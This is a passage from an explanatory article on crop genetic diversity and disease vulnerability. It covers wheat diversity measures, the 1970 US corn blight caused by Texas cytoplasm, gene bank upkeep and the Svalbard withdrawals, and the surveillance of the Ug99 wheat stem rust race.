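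National diversity can be higher than the diversity within any region. If one region grows only variety A and another only variety B, the country has two effective varieties, but each region has one. Chai and colleagues therefore also calculated diversity within each state. Allowing for kinship, Texas had an average of 6.8 effective winter wheat varieties a year over the century, while Wyoming had 3.2. The durum states had between 2.0 and 3.6 effective durum varieties.

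### DNA markers and the dispute over French wheat

DNA markers, sites in the genome where plants often differ, allow researchers to measure diversity without relying on pedigrees. The standard index is Nei's gene diversity:

H = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the frequencies of the different versions of a marker. Researchers average H over many markers. If they count each variety once, H describes what breeders have released. If they weight the varieties by area, it describes what farmers have planted.

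The index hardly changes when a rare version disappears, because a version found in 2% of plants adds only 0.0004 to the sum of squares. But many versions are rare. *Molecular diversity in French bread wheat accessions related to temporal trends* reports 609 versions at 42 marker sites in 559 French wheats, and about 72% of these versions had a frequency below 5%. A breeder looking for a new resistance gene may need a rare version.

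Old varieties also varied within a single field. *Tracking Changes in the Spring Barley Gene Pool in Poland* found that variation within cultivars was on average almost three times as high in old barley cultivars as in modern ones. Bonneuil and colleagues tried to include this variation in H_T*, an index introduced in *A new integrative indicator to assess crop genetic diversity* (2012). The index combines the number of varieties, their areas, the genetic differences between them and the differences among plants of the same variety.

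Bonnin, Bonneuil and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the decrease in the genetic diversity of wheat in France*, applied the index to the whole twentieth century and found that French wheat had become more uniform. They concluded that farmers had replaced variable landraces with purer lines, that different parts of the country had come to grow the same varieties late in the century, and that those varieties had become more alike.

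The early part of this decline is doubtful. *A new integrative indicator to assess crop genetic diversity?*, a critique of the 2012 paper, shows that the index counts some of the landraces' diversity twice. Suppose every landrace originally contained two versions of a gene in equal numbers, which gives H = 0.5. Seed banks have since narrowed each landrace to something close to a single line. About half of these lines will have one version and half the other, so comparing the lines already gives 0.5. Bonneuil and colleagues added to this an estimate of the diversity each landrace had lost in storage, which made the landrace period look far too diverse and exaggerated the later fall.

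The error should matter much less for recent decades, when nearly all French wheats were pure lines. *Temporal evolution of varietal, spatial and genetic diversity of bread wheat* covers 1980 to 2006, district by district. In northern France, farmers grew more varieties and spread them more evenly, but genetic diversity slowly declined, probably because the varieties they chose became more similar.

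The American study has the opposite problem because it treats every variety as perfectly uniform, including the old ones of 1919, and so misses any loss of diversity within varieties. American wheat diversity therefore probably rose somewhat less than the study suggests, though the fall in the top varieties' share of the land is not in doubt.

### Whether modern breeding narrowed crops

Mark van de Wouw and colleagues pooled 44 studies of DNA and protein markers in eight field crops, more than half of them on wheat. Varieties released in the 1960s were about 6% less diverse than those of the 1950s, but diversity later recovered and did not decline steadily over the twentieth century. *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* compares this trend with the one in greenhouse tomatoes, whose diversity has increased ninefold since the 1960s.

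The meta-analysis is good evidence against the claim that modern breeding has steadily reduced the diversity of the major field crops. But it measures the diversity of varieties when they were released, without accounting for how much of each one farmers planted. Diversity among released varieties can differ greatly from diversity in the field, as it did in Britain in 1959. The meta-analysis also left out landraces, so it does not measure the diversity lost when farmers first gave them up.

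Results differ between individual countries. Sthapit, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Population structure and genetic diversity of U.S. wheat varieties*, found no decline in genetic diversity among American wheats after the first short-strawed variety came out in 1961. German winter wheats registered since 2000 appear less diverse than earlier ones, according to *Detection of breeding signatures in wheat using a linkage disequilibrium-corrected mapping approach*.

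Different measures can give different impressions of diversity even when calculated from the same data. *Genetic diversity and selective sweeps in historical and modern Canadian spring wheat* reports that about nine in ten pairs of cultivars differed at 20–40% of the markers, which it describes as large variation. Yet by a kinship measure calculated from the same markers, 58% of pairs were at least as close as full siblings.

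### Shanyou 63

The rice hybrid Shanyou 63, one of the resistant partners in the Yunnan mixtures, shows how much land a single variety can cover. *Shanyou 63* (Xie and Zhang 2018) reports that Chinese farmers planted it on 6.8 million hectares in 1990, or 44.8% of the country's hybrid rice area. That share alone limits the effective number of hybrids to at most five, even if every other hybrid covered only a tiny area. Its share of all Chinese rice was lower, because many farmers grew non-hybrid varieties. From 1985 to 2001 it averaged 28.3% of the hybrid area.

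Farmers chose it because it yielded well in many climates and resisted blast. Its area declined from the 1990s, and Xie and Zhang attribute this to higher-yielding hybrids and demand for better-tasting rice. They do not report a collapse from disease, so such concentration does not always end in an epidemic.

Many of the hybrids that replaced Shanyou 63 were related to it. By 2010 breeders had used its male parent, Minghui 63, to develop at least 594 new male parents, and provincial authorities had approved 978 hybrids made with them. Hybrids with these descendants as male parents covered 28.7% of China's hybrid rice area between 1990 and 2015. As they replaced Shanyou 63, a count of varieties would show a large gain in diversity, but a measure that accounts for kinship would show a smaller one.

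### What the data leave out

Even the area of each variety is often uncertain. The US Department of Agriculture published it for 42 states every five years until 1984. For later years, Chai and colleagues had to rely on state agencies, and from 2000 they had figures for only 16 states, which grow 89% of American wheat. They filled in missing years by assuming that areas changed steadily between surveys. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated British areas partly from seed certification, which misses seed that farmers save. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) recommends checking census figures with more direct tests.

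The larger gap is that none of the long wheat series described here records which resistance genes the varieties had, so they cannot show how much of the crop one new race could have attacked. A public map of the varieties in each district and their resistance genes would fill this gap. No one could draw such a map for Britain from published data, because breeders do not always disclose the genes. For Australian canola, combining GRDC's resistance groups with the area of each cultivar in each district would give the effective number of resistance types there.

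Such a map would also need regular updates on the pathogen. Cultivars whose only resistance genes have failed, such as those in canola groups A, B and C, should count as one type, even if their genes differ. Where varieties have several resistance genes each, it is simpler to calculate the share of the crop that each known race can infect, as researchers did for Niigata's rice.

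## The 1970 corn blight, US policy and gene banks

In the summer of 1970, a new race of a fungus attacked American maize, and the country lost about 15% of its crop. Nearly all American maize hybrids were vulnerable because they shared a small amount of DNA outside the cell nucleus, which seed companies had bred into them to save labour. Counting the hybrids would not have revealed this weakness. Nor would calculating their kinship, because they came from many inbred lines with different genes in the nucleus.

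### Why seed companies used Texas cytoplasm

A maize plant has male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears lower down. To produce hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines in neighbouring rows and must stop one of them, the seed parent, from pollinating itself. Workers used to pull off its tassels by hand.

In the 1940s breeders found a type of maize, later known as the Texas type, that made no working pollen. The cause was in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Cytoplasm contains mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have some DNA of their own. A maize plant gets its mitochondria only from its mother. A breeder could therefore pollinate a Texas plant with a good inbred, pollinate the offspring with the same inbred for several generations, and end up with that inbred's nuclear genes in Texas cytoplasm. The new line made no working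 pollen either, so it needed no detasselling.

A farmer's crop still has to shed pollen, or its ears will stay empty, so the pollen parent carried a nuclear restorer gene, which restores fertility in plants with Texas cytoplasm. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Effects* describes a version in which only half the farmer's plants inherit the restorer, but they shed enough pollen for the whole field.

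Companies had other sources of male sterility to choose from. They preferred the Texas type because it did not break down in hot weather, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85–90% of American maize carried it by 1970.

### How one toxin could attack most of the crop

Texas cytoplasm contains a mitochondrial gene called T-urf13, which arose when pieces of other genes joined together. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* describes its product, a protein in the inner mitochondrial membrane. Plants with this protein are male-sterile, but exactly how it prevents pollen from forming is unclear.

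Southern corn leaf blight, caused by the fungus *Cochliobolus heterostrophus*, had been a minor disease in the United States. The older race O does limited damage. Race T has about a million more base pairs of DNA, including the genes for a poison called T-toxin, according to *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*. The toxin acts on the T-urf13 protein and makes the mitochondria leak. Maize with normal cytoplasm lacks this protein, so the toxin does it little harm.

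This is the reverse of the gene-for-gene pattern in rusts, because the plant's protein made it susceptible instead of resistant. Breeders who selected for male sterility had unknowingly also selected for sensitivity to the toxin.

There had been some warnings. Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017) dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines. Shortly before the epidemic, two Wisconsin scientists grew pairs of inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm. The versions with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to yellow leaf blight, a different fungal disease, while those with normal cytoplasm were resistant, according to UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025). Art Hooker of the University of Illinois noticed southern corn leaf blight in the autumn of 1969, but by then companies had harvested the seed for 1970.

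J. Artie Browning, who helped plan the zones for oat resistance genes, warned in his introduction to the 1969 Iowa State University volume that farmers were moving from double-cross hybrids to more uniform single crosses. Double crosses have four inbred grandparents, but keeping them would not have stopped race T, because those with Texas cytoplasm are just as sensitive to the toxin.

### The losses of 1970

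Race T spread through Florida, Georgia and other southeastern states between late February and June 1970. Winds then carried its spores into the Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. It could kill the leaves of very susceptible plants within two weeks, and it also rotted the ears.

Estimates of the loss are fairly close to one another:

| Source | Share of the crop lost | Value |
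|---|---|---|
| GAO's *The Department Of Agriculture Can Minimize The Risk Of Potential Crop Failures* (1981), a federal audit | 15% | $500 million to $1 billion at the time |
| Bruns | 15% | $1 billion at the time |
| *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* | about 16% | about $8 billion today |

The blight alone may have caused a somewhat smaller loss. Bauer compares the official 1 July forecast of the national average yield, 83.1 bushels per acre, with the December estimate of 71.7. Drought in some areas caused part of this 14% fall. Yields also varied widely between farms. Some badly drained fields yielded only 10 to 15 bushels per acre, while in the western Corn Belt the drought limited the blight.

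### Why the industry recovered so quickly

Seed companies could return to normal cytoplasm without breeding anything new. A male-sterile inbred cannot pollinate itself, so a company multiplies it by pollinating it with a fertile line that has the same nuclear genes in normal cytoplasm. The companies therefore already had a normal version of every Texas seed parent. They could use it to make the same hybrids, as long as they paid workers to remove the tassels. Durum growers, by contrast, had waited more than five years for new varieties after stem rust race 15B appeared.

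The companies still had to multiply the seed, so they grew extra crops over the winter. Shike reports that they had enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half of the 1971 crop. Some farmers had to sow grain saved from their own hybrid fields.

In 1971 growers planted more resistant seed than expected, especially where the blight had been worst, but Bauer considers the weather the main reason that year's epidemic was milder. Farmers planted early, and the weather from mid-July to mid-August was cool and dry. In late August about 5% of the maize area surveyed in the Corn Belt was severely diseased, and the year's yields were the highest on record. A warm, wet summer could have brought a second year of heavy losses. According to Shike, race T was no longer a problem by planting time in 1972.

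*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned*, published in 2024, presents the epidemic as bad luck rather than a grievous error by breeders. That defence is reasonable for the toxin, because no one had good reason to expect a gene for male sterility to make plants sensitive to it. But companies did not have to put nearly the whole crop in one cytoplasm. Shike describes 3369A, a new hybrid from the seed company Pioneer that still had normal cytoplasm in 1970. One field of it in Indiana looked so much healthier than its surroundings that farmers drove long distances to see it.

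Oat growers had ended a similar blight even faster in the 1940s by switching from Victoria to Bond oats, but the new crop was just as uniform, and rust soon spread on it. Browning (1974), in *Diversity*, thought that maize breeders had likewise removed the immediate problem but left the crop too uniform in other ways. Other kinds of sterile cytoplasm offered seed companies a way to avoid detasselling again. Gracen and Grogan (1974), in *Diversity and Suitability for Hybrid Production of Different Sources of Cytoplasmic Male*, report that companies were already starting to use types that resisted race T.

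### The 1972 study of genetic vulnerability

The epidemic led the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to examine other crops. Its 1972 study, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, blamed uniform breeding and extensive monoculture for the disaster and recommended that breeders broaden the genetic base of the main crops. National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) reproduces its figures for 1969, including these:

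| Crop | Number of major varieties | Their share of the planted area |
|---|---|---|
| Peas | 2 | 96% |
| Peanuts | 9 | 95% |
| Potatoes | 4 | 72% |
| Maize | 6 (inbred lines) | 71% |
| Sweet potatoes | 1 | 69% |
| Rice | 4 | 65% |
| Dry beans | 2 | 60% |
| Soybeans | 6 | 56% |
| Wheat | 9 | 50% |

Two varieties covered 96% of the pea land, so the crop had at most 2.2 effective varieties. Measures based on area alone, including these, cannot show whether varieties share a cytoplasm.

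The study's warning about dry beans proved accurate. Adams, who co-wrote it, later combined the genetic similarity of bean cultivars with the area planted to them and calculated that pinto beans were at the highest risk. Rust struck pinto beans in the two most exposed states, Colorado and Wyoming, in 1981 and 1982, and reduced yields by 25–50%. Until then, most growers had kept sowing susceptible cultivars. After a second, lighter epidemic in 1987, susceptible cultivars still covered 40% of the pinto bean area in Colorado and neighbouring parts of Nebraska and Kansas.

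### Committees, collections and audits

In the early 1970s the federal government and the states organised their seed collections into the National Plant Germplasm System. ("Germplasm" means seeds, cuttings or other living material that breeders keep for its genes.) Its older parts included an office that the Department of Agriculture had set up in 1898 to introduce foreign plants, and a national seed store that the department had opened at Fort Collins, Colorado, in 1958.

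The number of advisory bodies grew, and by 1991 they included a national board on plant genetic resources, a national germplasm committee and 39 committees for particular crops, according to the National Research Council's *The U.S. National Plant Germplasm System* (1991). The system held more than 380,000 samples, but the official who was responsible for planning had little authority over the budgets or management of individual sites. The council recommended making the system a separate agency within the Department of Agriculture.

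Auditors had been making similar complaints for a decade. In April 1981 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the system was not assessing how vulnerable crops were. The department had not updated the 1969 figures on varieties. That December, GAO's *Better Collection and Maintenance Procedures Needed To Help Protect Agriculture's Germplasm Resources* (1981) added that officials lacked adequate information on who all the curators were and what they had in storage. GAO's *Plant Germplasm* (1990) still found that data were often incomplete and not comparable between crops.

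### What farmers planted afterwards

By one measure, American maize became less dependent on a few inbred lines. The six most popular lines accounted for 71% of the hybrid area in 1969 and 43% in 1980. But another survey found almost no change in the breeding material between 1970 and 1975, and a comparison of proteins in commercial hybrids found no increase in diversity between 1981 and 1986. Less than 1% of American hybrid maize had any ancestry from outside North America.

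The number of wheat varieties grew from 263 in 1969 to 429 in 1984, continuing a rise that had begun long before the blight. Some smaller crops became more concentrated in a few varieties. A single sweet potato cultivar covered 69% of the crop's area in 1969, and by the late 1980s one cultivar supplied 75% of production.

Most breeders did not consider genetic vulnerability a serious problem. In a 1981 survey, only 5% of maize breeders and 25% of wheat breeders said it was. Donald Duvick, who ran the survey, concluded that maize breeders expected to replace a failed hybrid before farmers suffered large losses. Their experience in 1970 gave them some reason for this confidence, but most would not have had a ready substitute for a failed nuclear gene.

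US policy mainly changed what gene banks stored, because the boards and committees could advise on collections but had no power over what companies sold or farmers sowed. The seed industry made the clearest change in the fields by returning to normal cytoplasm within two seasons. Public research reached farmers more slowly, through new disease resistance. After the pinto bean epidemic, government scientists tested 1,118 stored bean samples for resistance to rust and released two breeding lines that each resisted 33 races of the disease.

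### How a gene bank keeps seed alive

To stock a gene bank, collectors first take seed from many plants in a field or wild population and record where they found it. Imported samples may then have to pass through quarantine. In GAO's *U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1997), 13 of the system's 40 crop committees reported that quarantine delayed the release of samples.

Staff clean the seed, dry it to roughly 5% moisture, seal it in airtight packets and store it at about −18 °C. They dry it first because ice would kill damp seed. A rule of thumb among seed scientists is that seed lives twice as long for every percentage point of moisture removed and for every 5 °C of cooling. Drying seed from 12% to 6% moisture and cooling it from 25 °C to 5 °C would therefore lengthen its life by a factor of

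2⁶ × 2⁴ = 1,024

The rule is rough, and seeds of some species die much sooner than others, so gene banks have to germinate a few seeds from each sample regularly. GAO reported that two major American sites should do this every five to ten years. In ten years these sites had tested less than a quarter of their samples, so testing them all would have taken more than 40 years.

When too few seeds are left alive, staff must grow the sample again and harvest new seed. They have to keep the plants from crossing with others and grow enough of them to preserve rare genes. Suppose 5% of the plants in a wheat landrace carry a useful resistance gene. If the gene bank regrows the sample from 30 random plants, the chance of losing the gene is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. With 100 plants, it falls to 0.6%. Regrowing also takes land and labour. At one American site, about half of more than 60,000 samples were waiting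 to be regrown in 1997, and GAO estimated that regrowing one collection could take up to 75 years.

Gene banks also send part of each sample to another site, in case of fire, flood or war. In 1997 only 61% of the American system's 440,000 samples had a backup at its secure long-term store. The main reason was that many samples had too few seeds to share and were still waiting to be regrown. Apples, bananas and other crops that growers multiply from cuttings are even harder to protect, because gene banks usually keep them as living plants or tissue cultures.

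The crop committees nevertheless ranked acquiring more samples as the best use of any additional money. More samples would have made the backlogs worse unless the system also received money to maintain them.

### From a stored sample to a cultivar

If one gene bank sample in 1,000 has the resistance gene a breeder needs, the breeder has to test about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding it. If good records narrow the search to a group where one in 100 has it, about 300 are enough. But three-quarters of the American crop committees said in 1997 that their collections had too little information on traits such as yield and disease resistance. They estimated that half of the useful test results were not in the system's database, often because the outside scientists who produced them never sent them in.

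The gene is usually found in an unsuitable plant. A landrace may fall over when fertilised, and tropical maize often flowers too late in a northern summer. Crossing such a plant with a modern cultivar brings in many unwanted genes and breaks up combinations that breeders spent decades assembling. The National Research Council reports that breeders therefore prefer to cross their best lines with one another as long as this keeps producing improvements.

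Pre-breeding bridges this gap by crossing the gene into better-adapted plants, usually through repeated backcrossing, and giving the resulting lines to breeders. For example, multiplying the stored seed might take a year, testing it two years, and six backcrosses at two generations a year another three. If a breeder then needs the usual ten years to develop a variety, farmers will receive it 16 years after the sample leaves the freezer. DNA markers can shorten this. Still, a gene bank could not have saved the 1971 maize crop, which depended on inbreds that companies were already using.

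### Svalbard and the ICARDA collection

The war in Syria provided the best test of a gene bank backup. ICARDA, an international research centre for dryland farming, kept about 150,000 samples near Aleppo, mostly of wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas, forage plants and their wild relatives. From 2008 it sent duplicates of many of these samples to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a frozen store Norway built inside an Arctic mountain. The vault does not regrow or distribute seed. Each gene bank still owns the seed it deposits, and only that gene bank can withdraw it.

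In 2015, after the war cut ICARDA off from normal use of its gene bank, the centre made the first withdrawal in the vault's history. It sent about 38,000 samples to Lebanon and Morocco, where its staff grew them for new seed. It made further withdrawals in 2017 and 2019, bringing the total to more than 100,000 samples. ICARDA returned the first batch of about 15,000 in early 2017 and has since sent back more.

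The backup worked, since the seed was alive and ICARDA could rebuild its collection in two other countries. Rebuilding took years because each packet contained only a few hundred seeds, which staff had to multiply before they could supply breeders or refill the vault. Until they refilled it, the withdrawn samples had one fewer safe copy. Some of the Aleppo samples had no duplicate at Svalbard. The rescue also depended on ICARDA surviving, with trained staff, records and land in safer countries.

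### Money and staff in 2025 and 2026

According to the FAO's third world report on plant genetic resources, published in 2025, gene banks worldwide hold about 5.9 million samples, but shortages of money and trained staff make them harder to maintain. Routine testing and regrowing of seed are easy to postpone because seed dies slowly and nobody notices at first. The Crop Trust, an international organisation founded in 2004, tries to protect this work by paying for part of it from an endowment instead of yearly grants.

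The American system has long been short of resources. Between 1992 and 1996, its main federal funding fell by 14% after inflation while the collections grew by 10%, leaving about 22% less money per sample. The collections have since grown to more than 600,000 samples, at 27 sites in 2026 according to the encyclopedia article *National Plant Germplasm System*. The old backlog figures may no longer apply, but the system now has considerably more seed to test and regrow.

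The germplasm system also risks losing experienced staff. NIMSS's *SCC80*, an undated planning document for public plant breeders, predicts that up to a third of the system's curators and scientists will retire within five years. In February 2025 the Department of Agriculture dismissed thousands of recently hired or promoted employees, including some who looked after the collections. According to press reports, the germplasm system lost about a tenth of its workforce. In March a federal employment board ordered the department to take the dismissed workers back for 45 days.

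That spring more than 15,000 people across the department accepted offers to resign. In July 2025 the department announced plans to leave its research centre at Beltsville, Maryland, over several years. A laboratory there manages the germplasm database, which breeders need to find useful samples among the hundreds of thousands in storage.

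## Ug99 and the surveillance of wheat rust

A resistance gene in a gene bank helps farmers only if breeders know which pathogen races it has to stop, and know it years before those races arrive. Since 2005, an international network of field surveys, laboratories and trial sites has tried to provide that warning for wheat rusts. Scientists set up the network in response to Ug99, a stem rust race from Uganda that could infect most of the world's wheat.

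### A new race in Uganda

In February 1999 researchers saw heavy stem rust on wheat in a nursery at Kalengyere, a research station in Uganda, though later reviews date the first sighting to 1998. Several of the diseased plants had Sr31, a resistance gene from rye that no confirmed strain had overcome. Pretorius, Singh and colleagues tested the spores on seedlings with known resistance genes and found that the strain, which they named Ug99, was virulent on Sr31 and 13 other stem rust resistance genes (*Detection of Virulence to Wheat Stem Rust Resistance Gene Sr31*, 2000).

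Breeders in many countries had relied on Sr31, probably in part because the piece of rye chromosome that carries it also has genes against leaf rust and yellow rust. Most wheats had no other gene that worked against Ug99. In *The Emergence of Ug99 Races of the Stem Rust Fungus*, Singh, Hodson and colleagues (2011) compared test results with the area of each variety in 22 countries of Africa and Asia. Resistant varieties covered 5–10% of the 75–80 million hectares. Against this one race, the whole area therefore had at most about 1.2 effective resistance types, however many varieties farmers grew.

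Tests against local races had not revealed how vulnerable many wheats were to Ug99. Singh, Hodson and colleagues (2015), in *Emergence and Spread of New Races of Wheat Stem Rust Fungus*, report that more than 90% of the American hard red spring wheats tested resisted the two most virulent stem rust races in the United States, but only 16% resisted Ug99. Stem rust had also done little damage in most countries for decades. In a preface quoted in Science News' *Wheat Warning*, Norman Borlaug wrote that breeders no longer treated resistance to it as a leading aim.

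### The response after 2005

Ug99 seemed to disappear for a couple of years, then turned up in Kenya in 2001 and Ethiopia in 2003. In August 2005 an expert panel called for a ten-point programme of action, according to SeedQuest's *Wheat in peril from stem rust outbreak, expert panel warns* (2005). The following month Borlaug, then 91, told donors and scientists in Nairobi that nobody else in the room had seen a stem rust epidemic. SeedQuest quoted him as saying, "Maybe we got too complacent." The meeting launched what is now the Borlaug Global Rust Initiative.

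Its members first had to find out where the rust was. The number of countries contributing field surveys to the new monitoring system rose from two in 2007 to 15 by 2009. By 2012 the system could track the disease across 42 million hectares of wheat in 27 developing countries, according to the Taipei Times (2012).

Breeders also needed somewhere to test their wheat against Ug99 without bringing it into their own countries. They sent seed to two sites where dangerous races were already present, Njoro in Kenya and Debre Zeit in Ethiopia. CIMMYT's *Threat level rising* (2006) reports that more than 85% of the wheats at Njoro succumbed, including some that had resisted the year before. By 2014 staff at the two sites had tested more than 350,000 wheat samples at Njoro and 87,000 at Debre Zeit, and about 40% of recent entries at Njoro had good or intermediate resistance.

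CIMMYT bred new lines by growing one generation in Mexico and the next in Kenya. It concentrated on combinations of partial resistance genes for the areas at highest risk. Pyramids of major genes would have taken four to six years to build, and other breeders were free to release the same genes singly in the meantime.

Farmers then needed seed of the resistant varieties, and the initiative aimed to have these varieties on at least 5% of the wheat land in high-risk countries. Wheat can yield 20 times the seed sown, so the harvest from 5% of the land could in principle provide enough seed for all of it the next year.

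### From a rusted stem to farm advice

Suppose a surveyor finds stem rust on a variety that should resist it. The laboratory steps below follow those of Pretorius and colleagues, with each round on seedlings assumed to take as long as their first. The times for transport and advice are rough estimates.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Collect rusted stems and send them to a laboratory | days, or weeks if they go abroad |
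| Infect week-old seedlings to get fresh spores | about 14 days |
| Multiply the spores on a variety that ordinary races cannot infect | about 14 days |
| Infect the test lines and score them, three times in succession | about 42 days |
| Combine the result with surveys and wind forecasts, then issue advice | a few days |

The laboratory work takes about ten weeks, or six if the three tests run side by side. Stem rust can go through five generations in ten weeks, so the result may come too late for the crop that supplied the sample. Confirmation can take longer. Scientists collected Ug99 in Iran in 2007, but the FAO did not announce it until March 2008.

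Wind models help identify which places to warn. Singh and colleagues traced the air leaving the two Iranian sites for 72 hours at a time. It mostly moved east, and sometimes north towards the Caucasus and Central Asia. These models show where spores could travel, but infection also needs live spores, a susceptible crop and damp leaves. Ethiopian forecasters therefore combine spore models with weather forecasts for about a week ahead.

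A farmer who is warned early enough can spray fungicide, if it is available and affordable, but cannot change to a resistant variety until the next sowing.

Mobile DNA tests can shorten the laboratory stage to about two days. *MARPLE, a point-of-care, strain-level disease diagnostics and surveillance tool* (Radhakrishnan, Cook and colleagues, 2019) introduced a kit with a pocket-sized DNA sequencer, first used on yellow rust. *A portable, nanopore-based genotyping platform for near real-time detection of Puccinia graminis* (Savva, Bryan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to stem rust and added a test for fungicide sensitivity.

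The kit identifies a strain's family, which is enough to recognise a known invader. But races in the Ug99 family can overcome different resistance genes despite having nearly identical DNA, so laboratories still test new strains on seedlings. Seedling tests, however, do not show when a strain has already lost one of its two working copies of an avirulence gene. The University of Minnesota's *UMN researchers find ties between international wheat stem rust epidemics and variation* (2026) describes a new atlas of these genes that could help laboratories spot such strains.

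### Where Ug99 went and what it damaged

Scientists had found seven races of the Ug99 family in nine countries by 2010, and eight races in 13 countries by 2014. These countries ranged from Egypt to South Africa and east to Iran. Three of the eight races cannot overcome Sr31, the resistance gene that Ug99 became famous for overcoming, but they have the family's other virulences.

Kenya suffered most from Ug99, which caused epidemics there in 2004. Farmers later turned to Mwamba, a variety protected by another gene, Sr24. In 2006 researchers found a race virulent on Sr24, at low frequency. By 2007 it had caused an epidemic on Mwamba, which was grown on about 30% of Kenya's wheat area.

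As of 2011, Singh and colleagues knew of no epidemic caused by Ug99 outside Kenya. Iran had reported no crop losses from it. Scientists identified a race of the Ug99 family in Nepal in early 2024, according to Colorado State University's *Cereals and Pseudocereals*. CIMMYT reports no later detections in South Asia.

The 2005 panel correctly predicted that the race would cross the Arabian peninsula, and it reached Yemen in 2006. The feared losses in Asia did not follow. SeedQuest reported at the time that Ronnie Coffman of Cornell University had calculated that a 10% fall in world yields would mean losing 60 million tonnes of wheat, worth $9 billion. He was illustrating the stakes rather than making a prediction, but no loss close to that size has occurred, and the world harvest of 2014 was a record.

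### Whether the preparation worked

The initiative's supporters credit the preparation with protecting wheat crops, a claim made in the title of a Cornell article by Matt Hayes, *Cornell-led Coalition Protects World's Wheat Crop*. Resistant wheats certainly became more common in breeding programmes. In the 2014 tests at Njoro, 38% of the Indian varieties and candidates and 57% of the Pakistani ones had moderate to high resistance.

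The timing suggests that the early warnings also overstated the danger, or at least its speed. When Ug99 reached Yemen and Iran, resistant varieties covered no more than a tenth of the wheat area in the countries surveyed, too little to explain why no epidemic followed there. Drought in Iran in 2008 probably helped prevent one. American spring wheat also remained vulnerable. Of 174 varieties and breeding lines tested in 2013, fewer than one in ten resisted Ug99. The crop has not suffered an epidemic because Ug99 has not reached North America.

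Preparation probably mattered more in East Africa, where wheat grows all year, so the rust never has to start again from a few spores. Elsewhere it was more like insurance. The absence of a disaster proves neither that the programme prevented one nor that the money was wasted.

Recent forecasts are more modest. CGIAR's *A crop disease without borders* (2026) uses the judgements of eleven wheat experts in a model of world food markets. It estimates that all races of stem rust together would put another 1 to 2.6 million people a year at risk of hunger between 2026 and 2050. In years when several major regions have outbreaks at once, the figure could reach 10 million, and world supply would fall by up to 20 million tonnes, a third of the loss in Coffman's example.

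### Ethiopia's replacement for its failed wheat

A different race caused the worst epidemic of the period. Ethiopia's popular wheat Kubsa became highly susceptible to yellow rust in 2010. Digalu, which became the country's leading wheat, resisted Ug99 and the yellow rust races then common, but it relied on the gene SrTmp alone against stem rust.

Tests at Njoro did not reveal the weakness, because SrTmp worked against the races there until 2014. Yet the 2011 review by Singh and colleagues had listed races in Ethiopia, Yemen and Pakistan that could overcome SrTmp. Races similar to TKTTF, the race that finally destroyed Digalu, had been present in Turkey since the 1990s.

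According to CIMMYT's *Digalu Race (TKTTF)*, the race first appeared in Ethiopia in a single sample from August 2012. Scientists did not find it there again until early October 2013, and by early November it had reached epidemic levels. That left less time to react than a full set of seedling tests takes.

The surveillance network identified the race and issued a warning, and the government organised a national campaign with extensive spraying. Farmers still lost up to their entire crop on more than 10,000 hectares. This was less than 1% of Ethiopia's roughly 1.6 million hectares of wheat, but the losses were ruinous for the farmers affected. The country had no seed of varieties that resisted TKTTF, so severe damage continued in the 2014–15 season. AgroSpectrum's *Global Wheat Health Alliance launched to combat fast-evolving crop diseases* credits the rust initiative with limiting the damage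 in 2013. The spraying plausibly did limit it, but replacing Kubsa with Digalu had left many farmers dependent on one resistance gene.

Breeders concluded that they should test wheat against several races. *Characterization of Ethiopian Wheat Germplasm for Resistance* describes trials of 111 wheats against four races in 2014 and 2015. Some wheats with good partial resistance to Ug99 were fairly susceptible to TKTTF. Only three wheats with partial resistance matched those carrying the major gene Sr24 against all four races.

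Danda'a, a later replacement that CIMMYT bred with several partial resistance genes, had almost no stem rust at Njoro in 2010. But *Wheat rust epidemics damage Ethiopian wheat production*, an analysis of a decade of field surveys, lists Danda'a and Ogolcho, another popular replacement, as susceptible to stem rust since 2019.

### Rust in Europe

Stem rust has also returned to Europe, where breeders had paid it little attention because farmers routinely spray fungicide. In 2013 researchers found one infected wheat plant in southern England, the country's first recorded case in 58 years. *Potential for re-emergence of wheat stem rust in the United Kingdom* reports that the plant carried the Digalu race. *Diversity in susceptibility reactions of winter wheat genotypes to obligate pathogens* reports that, after the Sicilian outbreak of 2016, the disease appeared in Serbian trial plots in 2017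 and 2019.

The more urgent problem in 2025 and 2026 is the yellow rust race that overcame Yr15. European scientists watched for it in plots at more than 80 variety trial sites. Aarhus University's *Wheat vulnerability to yellow rust in Europe in 2026* (2026) reports that laboratory tests confirmed the race in eight countries, including Ireland, Germany and Sweden. The university also tested more than 120 leading wheats from seven countries against the race, and their dependence on Yr15 varied greatly by country. Volunteers and advisers reported early infections through a phone app between March and June 2026.

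European growers are better able to cope with rust than Ethiopian growers were, because they have fungicides and breeders already had other resistant wheats. Jones (2026) reports in *Cereals 2026* that British farmers would be able to buy more seed of resistant feed wheats that autumn, about a year and a half after the outbreak began.

### Money for surveillance in 2026

The network that tracks these races depends heavily on CIMMYT. The centre lost about 40% of its budget, or $80 million, after the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and other donors cut back. CIMMYT's leaders warned that it might not survive another year without new money, according to the Pulitzer Center's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (2026). In February 2026 the US government awarded the centre $40 million, but the intended uses include breeding, seed collections and digital tools as well as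 disease surveillance (CIMMYT, 2026).

In March, CIMMYT and its partners launched the Global Surveillance Advisory System, which extends the wheat network to more regions and to maize. It will use the mobile DNA kit, according to the John Innes Centre's *CIMMYT-JIC partnership accelerates research, impact and global community building* (2026). A separate breeding alliance, announced in May, has $2.7 million to test thousands of wheats in five countries and combine resistance to several diseases.

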